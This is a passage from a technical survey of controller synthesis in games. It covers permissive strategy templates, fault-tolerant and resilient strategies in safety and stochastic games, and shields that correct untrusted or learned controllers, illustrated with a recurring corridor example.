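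The designer can rank the two criteria in advance, for example by minimising cost first and using penalty to break ties. Deciding whether a given pair of values is achievable under such a ranking is in NP. If the designer instead sets limits on both criteria at once, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Brihaye and Goeminne compute the full set of best trade-offs in exponential time.

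A strategy that must stay within two limits may need to keep track of how much of each it has used. If the environment has already forced a route that uses much of one limit, the agent may have to forbid a later detour that it could otherwise allow. When the criteria have a fixed order, a memoryless strategy is enough.

### Templates: rules instead of sets of moves

A multi-strategy decides turn by turn which moves to allow, so it cannot express "wait as long as you like, but not forever". Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, solve this problem with strategy templates, which consist of three kinds of rules about the agent's edges:

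- The agent must never take an unsafe edge.
- The agent may take a co-live edge only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of edges. If the play keeps returning to a state where one of these edges starts, the agent must keep taking edges from the group.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has to visit position 2 again and again. The template marks the three unsafe actions and adds one live group each for positions 3 and 4. If the play returns to either position infinitely often, the agent must play L there infinitely often. The template thus allows any finite wait but excludes endless waiting. Bernet and colleagues' multi-strategies cannot do both.

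Templates can still miss winning strategies. Suppose the agent has to keep visiting a state d. From state a, it can go directly to d or try b, from which the environment moves either to d or back to a. One winning strategy tries b first and goes directly to d only if the environment sends the agent back. If the environment always moves to d, the agent wins without ever taking the direct edge, which breaks the template's rule that it must keep taking that edge. Of the templates that Anand and colleagues compute, only the one for safety games captures every winning strategy. They cite an earlier kind of template that does so for other goals too, but it is more complicated and takes longer to compute.

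Computing a template takes the same worst-case time as solving the game with the standard algorithm. To get a concrete strategy from it, a program removes the unsafe and co-live edges and lets the agent alternate between the edges that remain. If an actuator failure removes one of these edges, the agent can often switch to another without solving the game again.

Templates also make it easier to add goals later. The program computes a template for the new goal and combines its rules with the old ones. The rules can conflict, for example if one goal requires the agent to keep taking an edge that another allows only finitely often. When they do, the program adds the requirement that the play eventually stop visiting the states with conflicts, and computes the templates again. This method can fail to find a solution even when one exists.

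Anand and colleagues tested their tool, PeSTel, on 1,400 games adapted from the benchmarks of SYNTCOMP, a competition for synthesis tools. PeSTel found the full winning region in every game. When it received all goals at once, it was faster than the existing solver GenZiel in more than 90% of the games. When the goals arrived one at a time, its speed advantage grew with the number of goals. The tests measure how quickly the tool adapts to new goals, but not how many winning strategies its templates leave out.

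Phalakarn and colleagues extend templates to games with random moves.

### Simultaneous moves

In all these games the players take turns, but a robot and a person in the same room move at the same time. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) adapts templates to games with simultaneous moves, where the agent may have to choose at random to win.

In their example, two robots move on a small grid, each going clockwise or anticlockwise on every turn. The first robot has to enter a green cell alone. If its moves are predictable, the second robot can always prevent this. If the first robot gives both directions a positive probability, it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

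A template's rules now have to restrict probabilities. An unsafe action must have probability zero. If the agent has to keep taking an action, the action's probabilities over all relevant turns must add up to infinity. A probability of 1/n on the n-th turn is enough, but 1/2ⁿ shrinks too fast. If the agent may take an action only finitely often, the sum must be finite. As in turn-based games, only the template for safety captures every winning strategy.

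The researchers converted 171 turn-based games into games with simultaneous moves. Their tool was often orders of magnitude slower on these than PeSTel was on the original games. They attribute this partly to the programming language and partly to the harder problem.

They also tested how often new goals conflict with old ones, using random goals on four games with 26 to 55 states. When both the existing goal and the added one were to visit certain states infinitely often, at most 36% of samples produced a conflict. Conflicts were more common when a goal required the play to eventually stay within a set of states. Random goals on four small games are weak evidence about real design problems, but they suggest that templates combine less easily than PeSTel's perfect record might imply.

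The last experiment tested whether the freedom in a template is useful at runtime. The second robot chose its direction with fixed probabilities that the first robot did not know. When the first robot chose both directions with equal probability, it generally needed about three steps to reach a green cell alone. It could get there noticeably faster by observing its opponent and adjusting its own probabilities within the limits of the template. The gain depended on the opponent's probabilities and on how strongly the first robot adjusted. None of the measures of permissiveness would have reflected this gain, because they count what a strategy forbids and do not measure what the agent achieves with the remaining choices.

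## Robustness as the number of faults survived, from 2009

A wide choice of actions helps an agent only if the action it chooses is the one that happens. All the strategies compared so far assume that it is.

Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*, illustrate the problem with a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes drives through spilled water, which makes its movements imprecise. No controller can guarantee that the robot delivers the coffee if the designer assumes that water can be anywhere at any time. A controller does exist if the designer leaves water out of the model, but its guarantee no longer holds once the robot drives through a puddle, where it may hit a door frame. *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies* also warns that adding disturbances to a model can make it too conservative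 for synthesis.

The corridor presents the same dilemma. Suppose the agent's motor sometimes runs backwards, so that L happens whatever the agent chose. If the model allows this on every turn, the agent loses from all four positions. If the model leaves it out, all 18 safe memoryless strategies look equally good. Since 2009, researchers have looked for a compromise by counting errors.

### Comparing the system's errors with the environment's

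Many specifications consist of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet if the assumptions hold. If the environment violates even one assumption, the system may do anything and still count as correct. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems* (2009), Bloem, Greimel and colleagues want a few environment errors to cause only a few system errors. They define ratio games, in which the system minimises the number of its own errors per environment error. The user decides which transitions count as incorrect, as Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues explain in *Specification-Centered Robustness*.

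Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, use a weaker requirement, that finitely many environment errors cause only finitely many system errors. Their example is an arbiter that gives two clients access to a shared resource. It must answer every request immediately and never serve both clients at once, on the assumption that they never make requests at the same time. One correct arbiter responds to simultaneous requests by refusing all later requests. A robust arbiter drops one of the two requests and continues as normal.

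For ten clients, adding this robustness increased the synthesised circuit description from 1,072 lines to 90,215 and the computation time from less than a second to almost an hour. In simulations, most of the robust systems made at most one error before recovering from an environment error.

Both definitions suit systems that can recover from their own errors, such as an arbiter that drops one request but can serve the next. In a safety game, an agent that falls into the pit has lost for good, so the useful measure is how many faults can occur before the system's first error.

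### Faults as extra edges

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016), in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, introduced a model that measures robustness by the number of faults survived. They add a second set of edges, the fault edges D, to the game graph. Each fault edge starts at an agent state and may lead to any state. When the agent chooses a move, the token may follow a fault edge from the current state instead. The environment does not control the faults, and the designer does not have to specify their probability or frequency.

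The agent receives no signal that a fault has occurred, but it can compare the state it reaches with the one it intended. If the two are the same, the fault made no difference.

A strategy survives k faults from a state if every play from that state is safe when at most k faults occur and the agent otherwise follows the strategy. The fault tolerance of a state is the largest k for which some strategy survives k faults from it. In the corridor with the faulty motor, the fault edges lead from 1 to 0′, 2 to 1′, 3 to 2′ and 4 to 3′. The environment can still push after a fault, so the agent can lose two positions after a single fault.

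Most of the literature uses "resilience", which is one more than fault tolerance for finite values. In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) give a state resilience k if the agent can survive k − 1 faults from there but not k. Resilience 0 means the agent loses even without faults, and resilience 1 means it wins only if there are none. Samuel and colleagues use the same convention.

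### Computing fault tolerance

Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, generalise the characterisation from the 2016 paper. Let Attr(X) be the attractor of X, the set of states from which the environment can force the play into X without any faults. Let B(X) be the set of agent states outside X with a fault edge into X. The algorithm starts from the set U of unsafe states and builds a growing series of sets:

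S₀ = Attr(U)

Sⱼ₊₁ = Attr(Sⱼ ∪ B(Sⱼ))

S₀ contains the states from which the agent loses without any fault. S₁ adds those from which one fault is enough for it to lose, S₂ adds those from which two are enough, and so on. A state's resilience is the index of the first set that contains it. If a state is in none of these sets, the agent can survive infinitely many faults from there.

In the corridor, S₀ consists of 0, 0′ and 1′. The fault edges from positions 1 and 2 lead into this set, so both positions join S₁. States 2′ and 3′ also join S₁, because the environment can push the agent from there to 1 or 2. Position 3 stays out of S₁ because R leads to 4′, from which the environment can reach only 3 and 4. Position 4 stays out for the same reason. In the next round, the fault edges from 3 and 4 lead to 2′ and 3′, which are in S₁, so S₂ contains every state. Positions 1 and 2 therefore have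 resilience 1 and tolerate no faults, and positions 3 and 4 have resilience 2 and tolerate one fault.

The proof that these numbers are right starts from a state that first appears in Sⱼ, with j at least 1. From there, the environment can force the play into Sⱼ₋₁ or to a state where one fault leads there. Repeating this brings the play to an unsafe state after at most j faults. The agent can survive j − 1 faults because it can always choose a move that stays outside Sⱼ₋₁, and the environment cannot force it in. Each fault lowers the index by at most one, so after j − 1 faults the agent is still outside S₀ and can stay safe if no more faults occur. The agent's choice depends only on the current state, so a memoryless strategy achieves the best tolerance from every state at once.

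The computation takes little more time than solving the original game. The program can keep the deletion procedure's counters from one set to the next. It handles each ordinary edge and each fault edge at most once, so the running time is still proportional to the size of the graph.

### What tolerance costs in the corridor

To keep its tolerance, the agent must avoid every action that could take it to a position with a lower value. At position 3, S is one such action, because a push then takes the agent to position 2, where a single fault is fatal.

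| Agent's position | Faults tolerated | Safe actions | Actions that preserve the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | R | R |
| 2 | 0 | S, R | S, R |
| 3 | 1 | L, S, R | R |
| 4 | 1 | L, S, R | S, R |

Of the 9 safe actions, 6 remain, which leaves 4 of the 18 safe memoryless strategies. All the removed actions are at positions 3 and 4, where the agent had the most safe actions to choose from. At positions 1 and 2 the agent can tolerate no faults, so every safe action remains.

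According to Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, the 2016 method uses the maximally permissive strategies that safety games have, which let the agent avoid harmful fault edges. The most tolerant strategies lie inside the maximally permissive one, and the designer finds them by removing actions from it. A designer who started from a narrower strategy, such as one that always plays S at position 3, could not recover that position's tolerance by removing more actions. Even a designer who cares only about robustness therefore has reason to compute the maximally permissive strategy first.

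An agent that has to fetch the object at position 2 loses a lot by preserving its tolerance. If it starts at 3 or 4, it can then reach the object only after a fault. The long-run average penalty is the same for the six actions as for all nine, so it does not measure this loss.

An agent that only has to survive one fault in total can regain some freedom by using the six actions until a fault occurs and all nine afterwards. This strategy needs one bit of memory and gives up any chance of rebuilding a reserve for a second fault.

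More space also increases fault tolerance. In a corridor with six positions, the tolerances are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so tolerance rises by one every two positions. Fault tolerance is therefore a coarser measure than distance to danger (the length of the shortest path to an unsafe state), which increases with every position.

### Where the fault edges come from

The result depends on which faults the designer includes. If the only possible fault is a jammed motor, so that S happens instead of the chosen action, positions 1 to 4 tolerate 0, 1, 2 and 2 faults, and the same agent in the same corridor looks much safer.

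Samuel and colleagues generate this list automatically for systems with continuous movement, such as the coffee robot. The designer supplies two bounds on the disturbance, a normal one and a larger one for rare spikes. Their program divides the space of possible states into a finite grid and computes, for each bound, which cells the system can reach from each cell. Transitions that are possible only under the larger bound become fault edges. The resulting controller is correct under normal disturbances and survives as many spikes as possible in the finite model. It is only approximately optimal for the continuous system, and Samuel and colleagues note that nobody knows whether an optimal controller always exists for such systems.

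### Goals other than safety

For goals other than safety, the agent cannot always avoid harmful fault edges and still win. In an example from Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, the agent can wait in a harmless state for any finite time, but waiting forever loses the game. To win, it has to move to a state where a single fault is fatal. The algorithm for safety games therefore no longer gives the right answer.

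Fault tolerance can also take a new value, for strategies that survive any finite number of faults but not infinitely many. Suppose that Alice's father keeps asking her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so this strategy survives infinitely many faults. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry, which must not happen infinitely often, so this strategy has the new value. If she sends her younger brother, he may break the jug, which would be a disaster, so this strategy survives no faults.

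Neider and colleagues assign a state resilience ω if the agent can survive any finite number of faults from it but not infinitely many, and ω + 1 if the agent can survive infinitely many. No state in a safety game on a finite graph has resilience ω. If a strategy can fail under infinitely many faults, some play enters an unsafe state after finitely many moves, and so after finitely many faults. The strategy therefore does not survive every finite number of faults.

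The general algorithm gives each state a rank:

1. States from which the agent loses without faults get rank 0.
2. If a fault edge leads from an agent state to a state of rank k, the agent state gets a rank of at most k + 1.
3. If the environment can force the play either to violate the goal or to reach a state of rank k or less, the state where it can do so gets a rank of at most k.

The program alternates between the second and third steps until nothing changes. The final rank of a state is its resilience, which is always less than the number of states. States without a rank have resilience ω or ω + 1. To tell the two apart, the program solves one more game, in which the environment may trigger a fault at every agent state. If the agent wins this game, it survives infinitely many faults.

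The third step requires solving an ordinary game without faults. The program does this at most about as many times as there are states, so fault tolerance adds only a polynomial factor to the solving time. For parity games, the total time is quasipolynomial, as is the best known bound without faults, and a memoryless strategy is still enough.

The algorithm requires a goal that does not depend on any finite beginning of the play. Safety violates this condition, since one early visit to an unsafe state decides the game, but the designer can fix this by making the unsafe states impossible to leave. Other goals require adding memory to the game graph. For example, if the agent may visit some state at most k times, the new graph has to count the visits. The resulting strategy can be larger than necessary.

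Strategies with equal tolerance can still differ in ways that matter. Neider and colleagues describe a game where the agent must repeatedly return to a state in which a fault is fatal. All strategies that do so have the same tolerance, but an agent that waits longer between visits is exposed to a fatal fault less often. As in the loop of Bouyer and colleagues, for every strategy with finite memory there is a better one with more memory. In another game, the move that leads to the better outcome also leads to a state with lower tolerance, so the designer has to decide how much quality to give up to survive one more fault.

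### Programs with unbounded memory

A recursive program can have infinitely many configurations because its stack of unfinished calls has no fixed limit. Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann study safety games on such systems. They ask how many faults, such as exceptions, a program can handle without violating its specification.

On an infinite graph, the sequence of sets S₀, S₁, S₂, … may never stop growing. The researchers therefore prove an upper limit on the finite resilience of the initial state and check every value up to it. The limit is doubly exponential in the size of the program, and the whole computation takes triply exponential time. If the stack serves only as a counter, finding the resilience of the initial state is PSPACE-complete.

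Optimal strategies exist in these games because every state has finitely many successors. Without that condition, an optimal strategy may not exist. Suppose the agent's first move is to choose any number n, and it then survives exactly n faults. The agent can survive any number of faults the designer names in advance, but no choice of n is best.

### Faults in systems with random moves

*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) extends the fault model to Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts and chance determines the outcome, and to stochastic games, which add an opponent. The goal now has a probability threshold, such as staying safe with probability above 0.9. A strategy breaks if faults lower the probability to the threshold or below.

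Grover and colleagues measure a strategy by its breaking point, the smallest number of faults that breaks it. This corresponds to what the earlier papers call resilience. Grover and colleagues instead use "resilience" for the largest number of faults that a strategy withstands, which corresponds to fault tolerance. They prefer the breaking point because the largest number may not exist. For example, a strategy might withstand any average below 2.5 faults and break at exactly 2.5.

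Chance makes the number of faults vary from run to run, so the designer has to choose how to summarize it. The expected breaking point is the smallest average number of faults needed to break the strategy. The worst-case breaking point is the smallest k for which an opponent can break the strategy while causing at most k faults in each run, except in runs of total probability zero. In one example, the agent has to reach a target with a probability above 0.4. One fault per run cannot break its strategy but two can, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. The expected breaking point is only 1.1, because the opponent can always cause a fault at the first state and cause one at another state with a probability of 0.2.

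Sometimes no finite number of faults is enough to defeat the agent, for instance when the opponent must keep causing faults forever to keep the agent from its target. Grover and colleagues then measure how frequent the faults must be. This frequency is informative only when the goal is to reach a target, because a safety goal fails as soon as the play enters an unsafe state, and later faults are irrelevant.

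| Measure | Evaluating a given memoryless strategy | Finding the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faults | Polynomial time | As hard as stochastic shortest-path games |
| Worst-case number of faults | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Expected frequency, when reaching a target | Polynomial time | As hard as stochastic shortest-path games |
| Worst-case frequency, when reaching a target | Polynomial time | NP |

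In a stochastic shortest-path game, one player tries to reach a target at the lowest expected cost and the other tries to raise that cost. Here each fault has a cost of 1. The algorithms Grover and colleagues use for these games only approximate the answer, though they converge to it in the limit.

Random moves also allow a finite breaking point to be arbitrarily large, whereas in an ordinary safety game on a finite graph it is always smaller than the number of states. For the worst-case number of faults, the best strategy may have to track how many faults the opponent has left, although a memoryless strategy is enough without random moves.

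### Testing the case against other fault models

Grover and colleagues argue that counting faults is better than the two standard ways of modelling them. They say that probabilistic models average over what usually happens and so hide how fragile individual decisions are, and that adversarial models are too pessimistic and rule out efficient paths unnecessarily. The corridor supports only part of this argument.

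An opponent who can trigger the motor fault on every turn wins from all four positions, so the designer has no reason to prefer R to L at position 3 under this model. The model is too pessimistic because it allows unlimited faults, not because it includes an opponent. Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann prove that an agent can survive k faults exactly when it wins a game in which the environment decides when faults occur and can cause at most k. Counting faults is therefore also an adversarial method, which limits the number of faults but is just as pessimistic about when and where they occur.

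For the probabilistic model, suppose that the motor fails on each turn with probability 0.001, independently of other turns, and that the environment always pushes. An agent that starts at position 3 and always plays R falls into the pit at the second fault, which happens within 100 turns with a probability of about 0.5%. If the agent plays S on the first turn and R from then on, the probability rises to about 9.4%, roughly twenty times as high. When faults are rare and independent, the probability of failure within a fixed time is roughly proportional to εᵏ⁺¹, where ε is the probability of a fault and k is the number of faults the strategy survives. Ranking strategies by probability of failure then gives the same order as ranking them by tolerance.

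The case against using probabilities is stronger when they are unknown, and Samuel and colleagues point out that an explicit probabilistic model of disturbances is often hard to obtain. Faults may also not be independent. If a loose cable always reverses the motor on two turns in a row, an agent at position 3 falls at the first incident, and the estimate of 0.5% is far too low. The guarantee that the agent survives one fault still holds, but it is no longer much help. Grover and colleagues mention another approach, in which the designer gives a range for each uncertain probability and plans for the worst values in those ranges.

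Samuel and colleagues add a second objection, which holds even if the probabilities are accurate. A strategy that succeeds with probability 0.995 might fail only when faults occur, or it might rely on something that can go wrong even without faults. The overall probability does not distinguish these cases, but fault tolerance does, because it requires the agent to win for certain when no fault occurs.

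Counting has its own weakness, because it gives every fault the same weight. Suppose one route fails after a single fault, which has a probability of one in a million, and another fails only after two independent faults, which each have a probability of one in ten. The second route tolerates more faults but is ten thousand times as likely to fail. Grover and colleagues say their framework could give faults different costs, but they leave this for future work. A designer with reliable failure rates should use them. Counting is most useful when the designer can list the possible faults but doesn't know how likely they are.

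### When the environment does less than its worst

Fault tolerance assumes that, between faults, the environment always makes the worst possible moves for the agent. Real environments often do not, and some strategies benefit from this more than others. At position 2, both S and R preserve the tolerance of 0, so the algorithm may return either. But if the environment skips a push, R takes the agent to position 3, where it can survive a fault, while S leaves it at 2. The designer can therefore remove S at position 2 as well, although this does not improve the worst case and would hinder an agent with work to do there.

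The benefit can be large, for example when the environment never pushes on two consecutive turns. An agent that starts at 3 or 4 and always plays R then survives any number of faults, as long as at least three normal turns separate them. A fault and a push can take it from 3 down to 1, but three turns later it is back at 3. The agent does not need to know that the environment is limited in this way. Its guaranteed tolerance is still only one fault, because an environment that pushes on every turn would keep it at position 1 after the first fault.

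An agent's choices still matter after it has left the winning region. If R is broken, the agent loses from every position against the worst environment, so under the rules of the game all its strategies are equally bad. But from position 4, an agent that keeps playing S falls only after four pushes, while one that keeps playing L can fall after two. A fault can also help the agent by returning it to the winning region. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann describe a choice between two losing states, only one of which has a fault edge back to that region. Their algorithm may choose either state, although the one with the fault edge is clearly preferable. They note that Dallal and colleagues had already addressed this kind of recovery for safety games.

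*Opportunistic Safety Outside the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set* applies a similar idea to control systems without a probabilistic model. Existing safety controllers for such systems are undefined outside the winning region. The proposed controller also works there, by planning for the worst disturbance it can still withstand from the current state. In the corridor with R broken, an agent at position 1 can survive a turn only if there is no push. It should therefore play S, which keeps it out of the pit until the next push, because L would move it into the pit immediately.

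## Shields around untrusted agents, from 2015

So far, the safe strategy has either controlled the system itself or determined which events a supervisor disables. From 2015, researchers used it in a shield, a component that corrects another controller only when that controller is about to make a dangerous move. The other controller drives the system, and nobody has proved it correct. Unlike a supervisor, a shield can also replace the action it blocks with one of its own.

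### Correcting a controller that nobody can verify

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) starts with hardware designs that can take too much computation to verify. Generating a correct design automatically instead requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself. A shield can be built from only a few critical rules, without examining the design. An engineer can therefore put a shield around a purchased component without seeing its source code, and certify the shield instead of the component.

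Bloem and colleagues require a shield to be correct, meaning that the combined system obeys the rules whatever the controller does. They also require it to deviate from the controller only when necessary, and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, the shield could ignore the controller and run a safe strategy, such as always playing R in the corridor. The controller presumably does many useful things that the critical rules do not cover, and the shield should preserve them.

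Their example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. These rules concern only the current moment, so the shield can be a pair of formulas:

h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

Here h is true if the controller requests green for the highway, f is true if it requests green for the farm road, and p is true if an emergency vehicle is approaching. The lights the drivers see are h′ and f′. Four of the eight combinations of p, h and f break a rule, and the formulas change the lights in exactly those four.

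Earlier methods for enforcing rules on running programs could halt the program or hold back its actions until they were known to be safe. A traffic light must always show a signal, so its shield must correct each output immediately, without knowing what the controller or the traffic will do next.

### Handing back control

This becomes difficult when a rule spans several steps. Suppose the green light may switch from one road to the other only after both have had a red light. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) compares two shields for this rule in a case where the controller wrongly gives both roads green at step 2.

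| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | both red | both green | first green | first green | both red |
| Shield A | both red | second green | both red | first green | both red |
| Shield B | both red | both red | first green | first green | both red |

Both shields obey the rules, but shield A has to make two changes after one controller error, because its correction at step 2 gave green to the second road and forced another change at step 3. Shield B made a better choice at step 2 and could hand back control at once.

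After a wrong output, the shield cannot determine which correct output the controller should have given. The 2015 construction therefore tracks every state the system could have reached through a correct output, and narrows the list as more outputs arrive. It counts a second error only if the new output is wrong from every state on the list. Bloem and colleagues describe this as treating the controller as "innocent until proved guilty".

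A k-stabilizing shield deviates for at most k consecutive steps after each error, counting the step of the error. In the 2015 version, a second error during this recovery period puts the shield in a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations. Könighofer and colleagues remove this restriction by solving two games in sequence. The solution to the first, a safety game, gives all the ways to keep the output correct while deviating only during recovery. The second game is restricted to these and requires recovery to end again and again. Its solution also makes each recovery as short as can be guaranteed. The running time is exponential in the number of states needed to describe the rules but does not depend on the size of the controller.

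They tested the method on an arbiter for a bus, a connection that several hardware components share. One rule forbids a new transfer during a locked burst of four. The researchers planted a bug that made the arbiter count the burst as finished one step too early, and the shield blocked the premature start of the next one. But the shield could not correct the arbiter's internal state, which still recorded the blocked transfer as under way, so the arbiter requested nothing more until that burst would have ended. The agent in the corridor would not have this problem if it observed its position before every move.

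The arbiter experiments used nine sets of rules, described by automata with 3 to 23 states. Without the fail-safe mode, building the shield took from 0.1 seconds to about 13 minutes. For three of the nine sets, no k-stabilizing shield exists for any k, because the controller can always prolong the recovery. Könighofer and colleagues introduce admissible shields for such cases. Wherever some limit on recovery time can be guaranteed, an admissible shield guarantees the smallest one. Elsewhere, it chooses the correction that allows the quickest recovery if the controller's behavior and inputs are favorable. It enforces the safety rules even when they are not, though recovery may then take longer.

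The fail-safe mode made little difference to the arbiter, but it can greatly reduce the size of a shield. For one common rule pattern, the shield had 49,840 logic gates without this mode and 2,901 with it. The smaller shield stops minimising its deviations after two errors in quick succession, so it suits controllers that rarely fail.

### Before or after the agent

The shields above inspect an output and replace it if necessary. Könighofer and colleagues also place a shield in front of a human operator, such as someone planning drone missions. At each decision, the shield removes unsafe actions from the operator's list. The operator may want to know why an action is missing, so the researchers add a program that finds a small set of rules sufficient to make the action unsafe and shows how the environment could exploit that action.

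In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. This is dangerous if some errors are irreversible, but a shield can prevent those errors both during training and after deployment.

Cano Córdoba defines both kinds of shield as functions. A pre-shield takes the history of the play and returns a set of allowed actions. A post-shield takes the history and the agent's proposed action, and returns the action to play. At position 2 in the corridor, a pre-shield allows S and R, while a post-shield leaves S and R unchanged and replaces L with one of them.

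A pre-shield needs an agent that can choose from a shortened list of actions. A post-shield works with any agent, but a learning agent behind it must be told which action was played. Suppose the agent proposes L at position 2, the shield plays R instead, and a reward follows. An agent that credits the reward to L learns to propose L again, which is dangerous if someone later removes the shield.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Follow the STARs* that a shield used during training ties the learned policy to one set of rules. If the rules change, the agent has to learn again, whereas a shield added after training can often be recomputed without retraining the agent.

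### Why the maximally permissive strategy makes the best shield

From the start, shields have used the winning region to decide when to intervene. Cano Córdoba proves that this choice minimizes interference. He defines the interference set of a shield and an agent as the states in which the agent might choose an action that the shield would block. A correct shield is minimal if, for every agent, its interference set is contained in that of every other correct shield.

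His theorem covers both arrangements for any safety game that the agent can win:

- The pre-shield that offers exactly the actions of the maximally permissive strategy is minimal, and it is the only minimal pre-shield.
- A post-shield is minimal if it lets exactly those actions pass and replaces all others with the choice of some fixed winning strategy.

The proof adapts the argument that no winning multi-strategy can allow a move out of the winning region. A correct shield has to work for every agent. If a shield allowed such a move in some state, an agent that chose the move there would lose, so the shield would not be correct.

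The argument assumes that play can reach that state under the shield. In the corridor, a shield that forces R at positions 3 and 4 never lets an agent that starts there go lower, so it could allow L at position 1 without causing harm. The argument holds without this assumption if a shield must be correct from every winning state.

A minimal shield never interferes with an agent that is already safe. For example, it would never change the actions of an agent that always plays R. Shielding a controller that is probably correct therefore removes little of its behaviour.

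Cano Córdoba's definition also avoids a flaw in the older, general definition of Bloem and colleagues, which requires the shield to leave the controller's output unchanged in every play that satisfies the rules. Suppose the agent stays at position 1 forever and the environment never pushes. This play is safe, so the shield must let S pass. But the shield has to decide before the environment moves, and if it lets S pass, a push would send the agent into the pit. A correct shield therefore cannot satisfy this definition.

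Cano Córdoba demonstrates the flaw with a small game of this kind and attributes it to the 2017 definition. This is only partly fair, because Könighofer and colleagues formally define an output as wrong as soon as it takes the play out of the winning region, which is the right test. The flaw appears only in their informal paraphrase, where the shield changes nothing if the controller does not violate the rules. The 2015 construction also uses the right test, so the flaw in the general definition does not affect its shields.

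### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem determines when a shield should intervene, but not which safe action it should play instead. Any winning strategy can supply the replacements, and at position 2 both S and R are acceptable. The next section describes one way to choose, by distance to danger.

A shield that interferes in the fewest states also doesn't necessarily intervene the fewest times. Suppose an agent starts at position 3, proposes L at positions 2 and 3, and proposes S at position 4. The environment could push at any time but never does. The table compares three correct shields, the first two of which are minimal. The last column gives the long-run rate of interventions when an agent tries to provoke as many as possible.

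| Positions where the shield blocks L | Replacement | Interventions with this agent | Long-run rate with the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | S at position 2 | every turn from the second | every turn |
| 1 and 2 | R | every second turn | every second turn |
| 1, 2 and 3 | R | once | every second turn |

With S as the replacement, the agent stays at position 2 and proposes L again on every turn. With R, it climbs to 3, steps back down to 2, and needs another correction. The stricter shield sends it up to 4 at the start, where it chooses to stay. That shield intervenes in one more state than the other two, but only once in the whole play.

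Whether this is an improvement depends on the agent's purpose. If the agent proposes L because it has work to do at position 2, the stricter shield prevents that work, and the low number of interventions does not reflect this loss. The minimal shield with S keeps the agent at position 2, although it has the most interventions in the table. Cano Córdoba notes a related limit of his definition, that it treats all interventions as equally important, and suggests giving them numerical costs when they are not.

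### Putting a price on interventions

A shield needs to account for costs when the goal is good performance as well as safety. A traffic light that keeps cars waiting slightly longer than necessary breaks no rule, so a winning region cannot determine when the shield should step in. *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) proposed shields that weigh the cost of intervening against the cost of letting the controller continue.

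Their shield S has two scores, both long-run averages. INT is the cost of its interventions. In the simplest case, each changed command costs 1, so the score is the fraction of commands that the shield changes. The price can also depend on the past, for example by charging 2 for a change that directly follows another. BEH measures how badly the system performs, for example by the average waiting time of the cars. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the scores, and the optimal shield minimises

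value(S) = sup E[λ · INT + (1 − λ) · BEH]

The supremum is over all controllers, and the expectation is over the random behaviour of the traffic. The game thus models the controller as the shield's opponent, even though the designer expects the controller to perform well on average.

Suppose that changing a certain command carries a penalty of 1, letting it pass carries a penalty of 3 for extra waiting time, and neither choice affects later steps. With λ = 0.5, the weighted penalties are 0.5 for intervening and 1.5 for doing nothing, so the shield should intervene. With λ = 0.8, they are 0.8 and 0.6, so it should not. At λ = 1, only interventions count, so the best shield never intervenes. At λ = 0, interventions carry no penalty, so the shield can ignore the controller.

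For a single junction, Avni and colleagues describe the traffic by the number of cars waiting in each of four directions, up to a limit. With a limit of five, this gives 6⁴ = 1,296 states. At each step, one car leaves each queue that has a green light, and new cars arrive at random. The optimal shield needs no memory, so it is a table that lists what to play for each state and command. Looking up an entry takes almost no time, however complex the learned controller is.

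In simulated road networks, the shields consistently improved the performance of learned traffic-light controllers. The researchers expected this for traffic patterns that were not in the controllers' training, but were surprised to find it for familiar patterns too. The shields also reduced the differences between controllers trained with different settings, so a poor choice of settings mattered less. Other shields gave priority to public transport, which would otherwise have required retraining the controllers.

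These improvements came from controllers that were not trying to do badly, while the value in the formula assumes the worst possible controller. In the corridor, a designer who penalizes each intervention and assumes the worst agent would reject the shield in the table that plays S at position 2. The designer would have no reason to prefer the strict shield to the other shield that plays R, because the worst agent makes both intervene every second turn. With the actual agent, however, one of them intervenes once and the other keeps intervening forever. A designer who knows something about the agent could use this difference, but would lose the guarantee if the agent later changed.

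Other researchers build the uncertainty into the safety rule itself, which blocks any action that is too likely to lead to harm. A later section covers these probabilistic shields.

### Limits on speed and acceleration

All the safety rules in the corridor concern the agent's position. A passenger also cares how abruptly a car brakes, and a regulator cares how fast it drives. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build shields for such rules. They compute speed and acceleration from successive positions s₁, s₂, s₃, …, with one time step as the unit:

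speed at t = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

acceleration at t = sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂

A rule of order k limits the k-th such difference, so it depends on the last k + 1 positions. Speed has order 1, acceleration has order 2, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, has order 3.

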